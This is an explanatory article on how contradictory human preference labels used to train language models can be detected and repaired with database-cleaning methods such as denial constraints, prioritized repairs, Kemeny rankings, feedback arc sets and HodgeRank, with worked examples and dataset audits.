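# Repairing inconsistent human preference data with methods from database cleaning

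## What preference data are and how they go wrong

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns first from large amounts of text and later from people's opinions of its answers. In the later stage, a developer shows someone a prompt and two responses and asks which is better. Each stored judgement is called a preference record, and the person who makes it is called an annotator. Language models now make some of the judgements too, and a model used this way is called an AI judge. Training on these judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though some of the methods do not use reinforcement learning.

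Preference records contradict one another when an annotator reverses an earlier choice, when two annotators disagree, or when choices form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Database researchers have long had methods for tables whose rows cannot all be true, and a preference dataset is often such a table. Whether those methods help depends on what the rows record and why they conflict.

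### One record, from prompt to row

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) reprints a record from Anthropic-HH, Anthropic's widely used collection of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. A user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. One response recommends a large dog bed, perhaps a pillow, and toys. The other advises the user to talk with the dog and let it say what it needs. The annotator preferred the second response. The record contains only the prompt x, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l. It has no field for the annotator's identity, the date, the strength of the preference, or whether the annotator thought both responses were poor.

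Some public datasets keep more information about each vote. LMSYS (2023), the group behind the comparison website Chatbot Arena, released 33,000 conversations with visitors' votes and included an anonymised user ID and a timestamp in each row. LMArena (2025), which now runs the site, lists these key fields for a release of 140,000 votes: a session ID, the vote's position in the session, and a winner entry that may also read "tie" or "both_bad". It does not list a user ID. Votes in one session generally come from one person, but that person is continuing a conversation and does not face the same question again. Prompts also almost never recur across pairs of models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry for the same data. Two Arena rows can therefore hardly ever contradict each other, even if many of the votes are wrong.

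Contradictions become visible when several people judge the same pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The first public versions of both contained only the combined verdicts, and HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, later released the individual judgements with the help of the datasets' creators. Nearly every popular dataset lacks repeat judgements of the same item by the same person. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, say this is why they did not use the better-known datasets. The same gaps recur across projects because developers often train on the same few public datasets, as *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* observes.

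### From a row to a training step

Most training methods rest on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each option a 0.5 probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that probability to 0.73, and a two-point lead raises it to 0.88. The model allows for noisy choices but assumes that a single scale underlies them.

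A reward model is trained on preference records to score responses, including those that nobody has judged. It is usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced so that it outputs one number for a given prompt and response. For each record, the training program computes the margin d = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) and adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss −log σ(d), which is small when the preferred response already scores well above the other. The size of the adjustment is proportional to 1 − σ(d), which is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.12 at a margin of two, so records that the model already fits have little further effect. The developer then trains the language model itself to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

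Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model on the records without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same shape, −log σ(m), with a different margin:

m = β [ log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ].

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability of response y under the model being trained, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy of that model saved before this stage. The constant β scales the margin. Each training step makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, with the frozen model as the baseline.

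To flip a record is to reverse which response it marks as preferred, either by mistake during annotation or later as a correction. The training program cannot detect a flip, so it runs the same arithmetic with y_w and y_l exchanged. Suppose a reward model has learned from other records that shopping advice beats nonsense, and scores the dog bed two points above the talk with the dog. A correct label would widen that margin with a force of 0.12, while the wrong label narrows it with a force of 0.88, more than seven times as much. In general the ratio is e^d, where d is now the margin in favour of the better response, so a wrong label pulls hardest when the model most strongly favours the better response. In DPO the same pull acts directly on the probabilities of the two responses, making the language model more likely to recommend talking with the dog.

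Collecting more votes does not fix this by itself, because developers usually reduce the votes to a majority label before training. Huang, Zong and colleagues point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) that DPO then treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote.

### The forms a contradiction takes

A comparison graph shows the responses to one prompt as points and each judgement as an arrow from the preferred response to the other. A cycle is a chain of arrows that leads back to its starting point, such as A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single ranking can agree with every judgement in a cycle.

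The simplest contradiction occurs when one annotator answers the same question differently on two occasions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, then judged the same pairs three days later with their earlier answers hidden. They chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. We can use these results to roughly estimate the flip rate ε, the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the correct one. If each answer independently reverses a settled preference with probability ε, two answers agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², and 68% agreement corresponds to ε = 0.2. This estimate comes from only ten people and is probably too high, since participants could also answer "about the same"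 the second time, which counted as disagreement.

Annotators are more consistent on some other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they repeated a rating, it never changed by more than one point, even when the responses were shown in reverse order. Judging how similar two texts are may be easier than judging which is better. But Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistency beyond the ten ChatGPT users. In the PRISM and PluriHarms rating datasets, annotators gave similar items very different scores.

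A cycle within one annotator's judgments is harder to detect. It cannot occur in a dataset with a single pair per prompt. Nor can it occur in a dataset like HelpSteer2, whose annotators score each response separately, because comparisons computed by subtracting one person's scores always fit a ranking. Where such cycles can occur, ordinary mistakes are enough to cause them, even when the annotator's true preferences are consistent. If three responses have a true order and each of the three comparisons is flipped independently with probability ε, the chance of a cycle is ε(1 − ε), or 16% at ε = 0.2.

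Disagreement between annotators is much better documented. Zhang and colleagues count a pair as diverging when annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs on which everyone expressed only ties or slight preferences. By that measure, annotators diverge on 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. These disagreements are contradictions only if we assume that one answer is right for everybody.

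Majority votes can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent, so a cycle in a table of majority labels doesn't necessarily mean that an annotator made a mistake. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce those majorities. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance of either response winning each comparison, although the annotators split two to one on each.

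### Why annotators contradict themselves and each other

Some inconsistency arises because annotators get tired, skim, or click through. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue among the influences on human judgements, along with annotator drift, a gradual change in how people label over a project. Researchers try to catch inattention with check items, such as a pair of identical responses that an attentive reader will notice are the same. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements for failed attention checks, incomplete response pairs or other abnormal behaviour. The re-judging results above suggest that annotators who are trying are still often inconsistent.

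Problems caused by unclear instructions are harder to detect. Asked which response is more "helpful", one annotator looks for information, another for emotional support, and a third for something to act on. Ghafouri and colleagues, who give this example, point out that someone who always reads the word in the same way will pass every test of consistency. The conflict appears only between annotators, where it looks exactly like a difference in values. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors. Unclear instructions are a task factor, and better guidelines would reduce the resulting disagreement more than better annotators would.

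Sometimes there is no good reason to prefer either response. If the form still makes the annotator choose one, the label is close to random, and flipping it doesn't help. This is presumably why Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, count a record as low quality if its prompt or responses are poor, not only if its label is wrong.

Real differences of taste account for much of the rest. Zhang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs and assigned causes, allowing more than one per pair. They listed differences in the preferred amount of detail as a cause in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) also distinguishes noise, which comes from inattention, vague guidelines or mistakes, from disagreement based on personal beliefs and experience, which it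 treats as signal that researchers ought to keep.

There is little to report about deliberate falsification. Huang and colleagues allow for annotators who supply adversarial labels but do not count them. An annotator who lies consistently is also harder to detect than an honest one who wavers, because the false labels need not contradict each other.

Another problem is shared bias, where many annotators make errors in the same direction, so their labels agree but are wrong. According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, annotators' knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases are a major reason why reward models often give too much weight to length and agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness.

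### An audit of Anthropic-HH

Yeh and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to measure how much of a real dataset is wrong, and for which of these reasons. They took eight reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and counted for each Anthropic-HH record how many gave the higher score to the response the annotator preferred. All eight did on 37.07% of the records, only one to three did on 18.66%, and none did on 7.11%, which included the dog record. All eight models matched the human label on only 22.29% of harmlessness records, compared with 42.40% of helpfulness records.

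Three annotators then re-judged 160 records, 40 from each of four levels of agreement with the models, and wrote down their reasons. Unlike the original annotators, they could answer that both responses were good or both were bad. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2025), a position paper by the same group, adds that the three were members of the group's own laboratory and knew the dataset well. Their verdicts are an example of trusted labels, a small set of records checked with special care and used to judge or guide the rest. The annotators judged the rejected response better in 25% of the records and both responses bad in another 25%. Their agreement with one another was moderate, with a Fleiss's κ of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

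Records that contradict all eight models make up 7% of Anthropic-HH but a quarter of the sample. The re-annotators favoured the rejected response most often in those records, so the sample does not show that a quarter of the whole dataset has its preference labels reversed.

The group identified six sources of unreliability from the annotators' notes. The table shows each source's percentage share among three kinds of suspect records: those where all eight models and a majority of re-annotators disagreed with the original label, those where a majority called both responses bad, and those from groups with low agreement among the re-annotators.

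| Source of unreliability | Label opposed by all models and by re-annotators | Both responses bad | Re-annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the original annotator | 64 | 0 | 2 |
| Highly subjective query | 6 | 0 | 28 |
| Different criteria for "better" | 6 | 25 | 29 |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6 | 0 | 37 |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9 | 39 | 0 |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both | 9 | 36 | 4 |

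In a typical mistake, a user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other activities, but the original annotator prefers the response that suggests board games. Travel recommendations are a typical subjective query, where one response may propose shopping and the other a zoo. Annotators may also apply different criteria when one response answers at once and the other asks a clarifying question, or different thresholds when they see the same flaw but disagree about how much it matters. In harmful pairs, both responses might explain how to cheat in an exam.

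The 64% figure, which makes automatic correction look attractive, should be read cautiously because it comes from at most 40 records, already narrowed to those where people had sided with the models against the label. Even among these, about a third were not slips.

So when a reward model disagrees with a human label, that is some evidence of human error. The audit supports this, since the re-annotators endorsed the original label more often as more of the eight models matched it. But it isn't proof, because a reward model has to score one response above the other even when both are dreadful. Reward models are also trained on preference records, so the eight may share a bias, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than that of eight independent judges. AI judges can agree with each other much more often than people do. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two of them gave exactly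 the same verdict on 82% of comparisons between research ideas, while human annotators did so on 44%. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), a language model scored research papers more consistently than people did, but the paper warns that the model may be repeating the same systematic bias each time. Reward models also do badly when the right answer is whatever a particular user wants. Those tested in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicted users' own choices 58.8% of the time on average, little better than always guessing the more common answer.

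Estimates of label noise vary accordingly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels in Anthropic-HH at 38.97%. The committee of eight would give 7% or 26%, depending on how many models must disagree with a label for it to count as noisy. The same paper estimates 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and 47.77% for SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes. If that many SHP labels were wrong, the dataset would be barely more informative than random labels. More likely, the Reddit votes and the noise estimate reflect different things.

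A developer can try to repair such a table by first stating constraints, which are rules that the records must satisfy together, such as that no one prefers both A to B and B to A. The developer then looks for a repair, a changed version of the data that satisfies the constraints and differs as little as possible from the original. Rival proposals rest on different assumptions about what went wrong. If some annotators are less reliable than others, it may be better to model each annotator's reliability and weight their answers accordingly. If errors are scattered and hard to locate, the developer can leave the records unchanged and train with a noise-robust loss, an objective designed to give nearly the right result even when some labels are wrong. If the contradictions are honest reports from people who want different things, they should stay in the data.

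## Preference labels as a database that breaks its own rules

An integrity constraint is a rule that the data in a database must satisfy, such as that each person has only one date of birth. These rules expose errors that nobody could find by reading one row at a time. Similarly, a developer may not know whether a particular preference label is right, but can still tell that three labels cannot all be right if they rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. This is the basic argument for treating preference data as a database in need of repair.

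### A payroll with too many salaries

The payroll below merges two small tables from Staworko, Chomicki and Marcinkowski (2009), in *Prioritized Repairing and Consistent Query Answering in Relational Databases*.

| Name | Role | Salary | Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | employee | $40k | IT |
| John | employee | $50k | IT |
| John | employee | $80k | IT |
| Mary | manager | $70k | IT |

Two constraints apply. Each employee has a single salary and department, and no employee earns more than the manager of the same department. The single-salary rule is a functional dependency, which means that rows agreeing in some columns (here the name) must also agree in certain others (the salary and department). The manager rule is not one, because it compares amounts and doesn't require them to match. Both rules belong to a broader class, the denial constraints, which forbid particular combinations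 of rows:

not [ rows r₁, …, r_m are all in the table, and condition φ holds among their values ].

A conflict is a minimal set of rows that together break a constraint. Each pair of John's three rows conflicts, and his $80k row also conflicts with Mary's row. If we draw each row as a point and each conflict as a line, we get a conflict graph with four lines. Some constraints take three or more rows to break. We draw those conflicts as loops around the rows involved, which makes the drawing a conflict hypergraph.

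### Two rules for preference records

Write Pref(u, p, a, b) for a record in which annotator u, given prompt p, preferred response a to response b. The rule against reversed pairs is

not [ Pref(u, p, a, b) and Pref(u, p, b, a) ],

and the rule against three-way cycles is

not [ Pref(u, p, a, b) and Pref(u, p, b, c) and Pref(u, p, c, a) ].

Because u appears throughout, each rule applies to one person's records. A developer can instead let the records come from different people, but then any two annotators who disagree break a rule. Datasets without annotator IDs, such as Anthropic-HH, allow only the second version.

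The reversal rule can be written as a functional dependency. If the table has one column for the pair and another for the winner, the annotator, prompt and pair together must determine the winner. The cycle rule cannot be written this way, because a table that violates a functional dependency always contains two rows that conflict, while any two records from a three-way cycle are compatible.

If annotators have compared every pair of responses to a prompt, these two rules are enough. Suppose they preferred A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A, which is a cycle of four. They have also compared A with C. If C won, A, B and C form a three-way cycle. If A won, A, C and D form one. The same reasoning applies to longer cycles. But preference data are rarely this complete. If nobody compared A with C or B with D, the four records contradict one another without containing a three-way cycle. The developer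 then needs a rule for cycles of four, another for cycles of five, and so on up to the number of responses.

A dataset can also lack cycles because none were possible. If B has beaten both A and C, no result between A and C can complete a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which introduces a dataset of judgements on long answers, marks such triples as not testable. When older models acted as judges, it found three-way cycles at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

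### Deleting, correcting and trusting

Adding rows cannot fix a violation of a denial constraint, because the forbidden combination would still be in the table. The only possible repairs are deleting rows or changing the values in them.

The payroll has three repairs by deletion. Two of them keep Mary's row and one of John's lower salaries, and the third keeps only John at $80k. All three are minimal because restoring any deleted row would break a rule again, although the John-only repair deletes three rows and the others delete two. *Computing Optimal Repairs for Functional Dependencies* (Livshits, Kimelfeld and Roy, 2017) studies a stricter standard, under which a repair must delete the fewest rows or change the fewest cells. It also lets each row have a weight, so that altering a trusted row carries a larger penalty.

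Removing every cycle from a set of comparisons takes the same minimum number of changes whether the developer deletes records or flips them. For most other tables, the minimum number of deletions and the minimum number of corrections can be very different. If deleting k comparisons removes every cycle, some ranking agrees with all the remaining records, and the developer could instead flip those k records to match it. Conversely, if flipping k records removes every cycle, so does deleting them. The choice still matters for training, because flipping creates k labels that no annotator gave.

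An easy way to build a repair by deletion is to go through the rows in any order and keep each one that doesn't break a rule together with the rows already kept. A prioritized repair uses information about trust to decide which of two conflicting rows to keep. Staworko and colleagues suggest using the age of a row, the reliability of its source, or the values in it. For preference data, a developer might trust an expert over a crowd worker. They might also trust "much better" over "slightly better", since the ten ChatGPT users who judged their pairs twice repeated their strong preferences more often.

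Entering such priorities by hand for every pair of records is impractical. *A Rule-Based Approach to Specifying Preferences over Conflicting Facts* (Bienvenu, Bourgaux and colleagues, 2025) generates them from rules about dates and other metadata. These rules can conflict. When a crowd worker contradicts an expert's older record, "newest first" favors the worker's record and "experts first" favors the expert's, so the priorities form a cycle. The paper studies which sets of rules can never produce cycles and offers ways to break those that do arise. A developer may therefore have to remove cycles from the priorities before using them to remove cycles from people's preferences.

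Consistent query answering avoids choosing a repair by accepting only answers that hold in every repair. *Priority-Based Conflict Resolution in Inconsistent Relational Databases* (Staworko and Chomicki, 2005) gives an example in which one row puts Alice in department A and another puts her in department B. Mary manages A. For B, an old row names Bob as manager and a newer row names Mary. It is not certain that Alice works for Mary, because one repair puts Alice in B under Bob. If newer rows take priority, Mary manages both departments, so Alice works for her in either one.

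Applied to preference data, this would mean training only on comparisons that come out the same way in every repair. Deleting every record involved in a conflict is cruder and can lose information. Chomicki and Marcinkowski's *Minimal-Change Integrity Maintenance Using Tuple Deletions* gives the example of a man called Brown, who has two street addresses in Amherst. His street is uncertain, but his city is the same in both repairs. Deleting both records would lose the city too.

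### Five annotators and three responses

Suppose five annotators judge all three pairs of responses to one prompt. They prefer A to B by 4 votes to 1, B to C by 4 to 1, and C to A by 3 to 2, so the majorities form a cycle. At least one annotator must also have voted in a cycle. Eleven of the fifteen votes agree with the majority cycle. An annotator with a consistent ranking can cast at most two of these, so five consistent annotators could cast at most ten.

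To find the cheapest repair of the pooled votes, count how many votes each possible ranking overrules.

| Ranking, best to worst | A–B votes overruled | B–C votes overruled | A–C votes overruled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

The ranking A, B, C overrules the fewest votes, with five. It places A above C, although the majority preferred C, because any ranking with C above A must overrule four votes on at least one of the other pairs.

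Every pair drew at least one vote in each direction, so all six rankings yield repairs that are minimal in the weaker sense, and no comparison comes out the same way in all six. Under the stricter standard, which counts only the repair with the fewest changes, A over B, B over C and A over C all become certain.

Now suppose that every majority is 3 to 2. The rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B are equally good repairs, because each overrules seven votes and the other three rankings each overrule eight. A beats B in two of the repairs and loses in the third, and the same is true of B against C and C against A, so none of these three preferences is certain. The votes may not contain a mistake, because five annotators who each rank consistently but don't all agree can produce them.

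A developer who stores only majority labels is in the same position even if the original votes were 4–1, 4–1 and 3–2, because the three arrows now have equal weight and reversing any of them breaks the cycle. The Slater rule chooses the ranking that reverses the fewest majorities, as *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) explains. Finding the Kemeny ranking, which overrules the fewest individual votes, requires the vote counts.

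### When the Kemeny ranking is the likeliest truth

There is a statistical reason for counting overruled votes. Suppose one ranking is correct, and each vote is flipped independently with the same probability ε. If a ranking R is the truth and it overrules k of the N votes, then those k votes are flips and the other N − k are not. The probability of seeing these votes is therefore

P(votes | R) = ε^k (1 − ε)^(N − k) = (1 − ε)^N × (ε / (1 − ε))^k.

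The factor (1 − ε)^N is the same for every ranking. When ε is below one half, ε / (1 − ε) is below 1, so each extra overruled vote makes a ranking less likely, and the Kemeny ranking is the most likely. When ε is exactly one half, the votes carry no information, and when it is above one half, the most likely ranking is the one that overrules the most votes. To find the most likely ranking, the developer therefore only needs to know that ε is below one half, not its exact value.

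The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, whom Young (1988) credits in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* with a statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking. Finding the single best response is a slightly different problem. According to *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012), Young showed that when votes are noisy enough, the option most likely to be best is the winner of the Borda count, which here means adding up the votes each response receives. In the five-annotator example, A has six votes, B five and C four, so both methods put A first.

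The most likely ranking can still be more likely wrong than right. If all six rankings were equally plausible before the votes, the ranking A, B, C has an 86% chance of being right at a flip rate of 0.2. With the same votes and the same repair, that chance falls to 38% at a flip rate of 0.4.

The assumption of a common flip rate has some support. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency was routine for the typical annotator rather than confined to a few unreliable people. If the rates differ between annotators and the developer knows them, the same derivation gives each vote a weight of log((1 − ε) / ε), where ε is that annotator's flip rate. An annotator who errs 5% of the time then counts about seven times as much as one who errs 40%. Flip rates that differ between pairs of responses are harder to handle, because people flip close calls more often than easy ones. Shared bias is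 worse, because the formula counts one error made by five annotators as five pieces of evidence.

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the fifteen original votes produces the same ranking without any repair, with A above B and B above C. But it gives A only a 57% chance of beating B, although 80% of the annotators preferred A, because the votes for C over A pull the scores closer together. If the developer flips the five overruled votes, every pair becomes unanimous and the best-fitting score gaps grow without limit. Repair therefore leaves the model's ranking unchanged here but makes the model far more confident than the original votes justify.

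### The same count in economics

Economists face a similar problem when a shopper's choices don't fit any consistent set of preferences. The Houtman–Maks index measures the smallest share of choices that one must discard so that the rest fit a single preference order. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, proposed the swaps index, which also takes into account how bad each choice was. For a given preference order P, it counts how many available options rank above the one the person chose, then looks for the order with the lowest total:

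I = min over P of Σ f(S, a) × (number of options in S that P ranks above a).

Here f(S, a) is the share of observations in which the person faced the menu S and chose a. With two options, at most one can rank above the choice, so the two indices are equal. Both are 5/15 for the five annotators' pooled votes, and the preference order that achieves this is the Kemeny ranking. The indices differ on larger menus. If an annotator picks the worst of four responses, the Houtman–Maks index counts one bad choice and the swaps index counts three swaps.

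Apesteguia and Ballester also prove that the swaps index recovers a person's true preferences if, for any two options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse one, counting all menus that contain both. This condition allows error rates to differ from pair to pair, whereas the derivation of the Kemeny ranking assumes the same error rate for every pair.

When every menu has two options, the theorem's condition means that every majority is right, but majorities that form a cycle cannot all be right. The theorem is reassuring if more votes would eventually make the cycle disappear, but it doesn't help a developer choose a repair from the votes already collected. The condition can also fail when people overlook options, for example if an annotator never finishes reading the longer response. Lu (2023) extended the result to consumer choices with infinitely many possible purchases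 and again found that some models of behaviour meet the condition while others violate it.

### The smallest change may be the wrong one

A repair can satisfy every rule and leave the data less accurate. *Holistic Data Cleaning* (Chu, Ilyas and Papotti) describes a table that wrongly lists an Arizona employee's city as New York. This breaks the rule that a city determines a state. Changing the employee's state to New York satisfies the rule with one edit but adds a second error. The developer can detect the wrong city only by also considering another rule, that New York staff earn more than colleagues in the same role elsewhere. The employee's salary is too low for New York, and changing the city satisfies both rules.

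Isolated three-way cycles in preference data offer no such help. Suppose a prompt has three responses with a true order, each pair has one vote, and the flip rate is 0.2. When a cycle appears, it contains one wrong label 80% of the time and two wrong labels 20% of the time, for an average of 1.2. Flipping any one of the three labels breaks the cycle, so the developer picks one at random. If there was one wrong label, this corrects it a third of the time and otherwise creates another. Over all such cycles, the average number of wrong labels rises to 1.4. Deleting a label at random instead leaves the error rate unchanged, on average, at 40%.

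Minimal repair therefore needs a tie-breaker, such as vote counts, trust, or overlapping comparisons. Suppose the true order of four responses is A, B, C, D, every pair has been compared, and the only wrong label says D beats A. That label is part of every cycle, and flipping it is the only repair that changes a single label. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) argues more generally that judgements involved in more cycles are more likely to be wrong. Its method uses an AI judge to compare every pair of responses, which provides the overlap. Most human preference datasets have far fewer comparisons per prompt.

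In a test on an ordinary database, Chu and colleagues introduced errors into hospital records and tried to repair them using functional dependencies. When 5% of the cells were wrong, about 90% of the method's corrections were right, with partial credit for changing a wrong cell to another wrong value. But the method missed many errors because they broke no rule. Preference labels would be harder to repair in one respect, because a flipped label looks like any other label, whereas the researchers corrupted text by replacing a character with an X, which usually produces a value that looks odd beside the correct ones.

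*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a method that trains a reward model and checks it against labels that people have verified. When raw labels form cycles that contradict this model, the method corrects those labels or gives them less weight. This is a practical compromise that resembles prioritized repair, with the verified labels as the trusted source. The full process combines people, language models and a search for examples like those the reward model gets wrong. It reached 93% agreement with human judgements on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. These figures don't show how much the treatment of cycles contributed. Giving suspect labels less weight is also closer to soft constraints, which penalize violations without forbidding them, than to strict repair.

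### How hard it is to find a repair

Some repair problems have efficient algorithms, meaning ones whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the database's size. Others are NP-hard, and no known efficient algorithm solves every case. The table separates results for denial constraints in general from results only for functional dependencies.

| Task | Applies to | Result |
|---|---|---|
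| Check whether a table is a minimal repair by deletion | All denial constraints | Efficient |
| Decide whether a given row survives in every such repair | All denial constraints | Efficient |
| Delete the fewest rows | All denial constraints | NP-hard in general |
| Delete the fewest rows | Functional dependencies only | Efficient for some sets of rules, NP-hard for all others |
| Change the fewest cells | Functional dependencies with one column on the left only | Efficient for some sets of rules, NP-hard for all others |

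Chomicki and Marcinkowski proved the efficiency results for denial constraints. They also showed that more complicated questions, such as whether two rows with matching values always exist, can be hard to answer consistently under a single functional dependency. Livshits and colleagues identified exactly which sets of functional dependencies allow an efficient search for the fewest deletions. For the other sets, even getting arbitrarily close to the minimum is NP-hard, but an efficient algorithm can always find a repair that deletes at most twice the minimum number of rows.

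Repairs that change cells took longer to understand. *Optimal Repairs for Unary Functional Dependencies* (Kimelfeld and Livshits, 2026) settled the case where each rule has a single column that determines others. The problem can be solved efficiently when the rules split into groups with no columns in common, and within each group either one column determines all the rest or two columns determine each other. Every other case is NP-hard. The proof also covers two cases whose earlier published proofs, one co-written by Livshits, were flawed.

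Priorities can make checking a repair harder, depending on what it means to respect them. Staworko and colleagues call a repair globally optimal if no group of its rows can be swapped for deleted rows so that each row removed has a more trusted replacement. Checking global optimality is already hard for denial constraints, but checking Pareto optimality or completion optimality is efficient. Pareto optimality rejects a repair only if, in some swap, every restored row is more trusted than every row it replaces. Completion optimality accepts a repair if some way of filling in the missing priorities leads to it.

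For preference records, the reversal rule is easy to enforce by keeping the more common answer to each repeated question. The results on functional dependencies don't cover the cycle rule. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, but *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* notes that efficient methods can get as close to the minimum as one likes. Most developers won't need these methods for a single prompt, because a computer can check every possible ranking of ten or fewer responses. Four responses have 24 rankings, and ten have about 3.6 million. Twenty have more than two billion billion, which is too many to check one by one.

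## Removing cycles from graphs of comparisons

A feedback arc set is a set of arrows that contains at least one arrow from every cycle in a graph, so deleting the set leaves no cycles. The minimum feedback arc set is the smallest such set. If the graph has one arrow for each vote, finding this set is equivalent to finding the Kemeny ranking, because the deleted arrows are the votes that disagree with the ranking.

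Reversing the arrows in a minimum set removes every cycle, just as deleting them does, because each one points against the ranking that fits the rest. Reversal can fail when the set is larger than necessary. For example, deleting all three arrows of the cycle A to B, B to C, C to A removes the cycle, but reversing them creates a new cycle in the opposite direction.

The smallest set of comparisons whose removal breaks every cycle is hard to compute, because cycles overlap and their number can grow exponentially with the number of responses. A computer can instead look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons, then remove those comparisons. It doesn't have to check every ranking, because it can find the best order for each small subset of responses and build up to larger subsets. Twenty responses have only about a million subsets, but each extra response doubles that number,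 and the problem remains NP-hard even when the data include every pair.

### A greedy method on five responses

Many systems use a faster approximate method, which Eades, Lin and Smyth published in 1993. It builds a ranking from both ends:

1. Place any response with no wins at the bottom of the ranking, and remove it and its comparisons from the graph. Repeat until no such response is left.
2. Do the same at the top of the ranking for any response with no losses.
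3. If every remaining response has both wins and losses, take the one with the most wins minus losses and place it next from the top. Then return to step 1.

When the ranking is complete, the method deletes every arrow that points from a lower response to a higher one.

*Voting with the Graph* illustrates greedy cycle removal with five responses whose true order is A, B, C, D, E. The judge compares all ten pairs and makes one mistake, preferring E to B.

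| Responses left | Wins minus losses | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | A +4, B 0, C 0, D −2, E −2 | A has no losses and goes first |
| B, C, D, E | B +1, C +1, D −1, E −1 | B and C tie for the highest score; B goes second |
| C, D, E | C +2, D 0, E −2 | E has no wins left and goes last |
| C, D | C +1, D −1 | D has no wins left and goes fourth |
| C | 0 | C takes the remaining place |

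Only the arrow from E to B points backwards, so the method deletes it. In the original graph, B and C had two wins each, and D and E had one each, so counting wins could not separate B from C or D from E. After the deletion, wins minus losses are 4, 1, 0, −2 and −3, which gives the true order.

The method happened to break the tie between B and C the right way. If it had placed C second, B, D and E would have formed a cycle with one win and one loss each. Choosing B next would give the ranking A, C, B, D, E, and the method would delete the correct arrow from B to C as well as the wrong arrow. A developer can fix this by putting back each deleted arrow that doesn't create a cycle, which here restores the arrow from B to C.

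### Separating a ranking from what circulates

Deletion either keeps a comparison or discards it. HodgeRank, a method that Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, introduced, instead splits each comparison into a part that fits one ranking and a part that doesn't. Let Y_ij be the average margin by which voters prefer response i to response j, from −1 to 1, and let w_ij be the number of votes on that pair. HodgeRank chooses the scores s that minimize

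Σ w_ij (s_i − s_j − Y_ij)².

The score gaps s_i − s_j are the part of the comparison data that fits a ranking. The remainder circulates, meaning that after weighting by votes, the flow into each response equals the flow out of it. Finding the scores is an ordinary least-squares problem that can be solved quickly even for large graphs.

The five annotators preferred A to B by 4–1, B to C by 4–1, and C to A by 3–2, so the margins around the cycle are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. Their average, 0.47, is the cyclic part of each margin. Subtracting it leaves margins that match the differences between scores of 0.13 for A, 0 for B and −0.13 for C. These scores give the same order as the Kemeny ranking, but the differences between them account for only 14% of the sum of the squared margins. Jiang and colleagues use the size of the cyclic part to judge whether a ranking is worth trusting at all.

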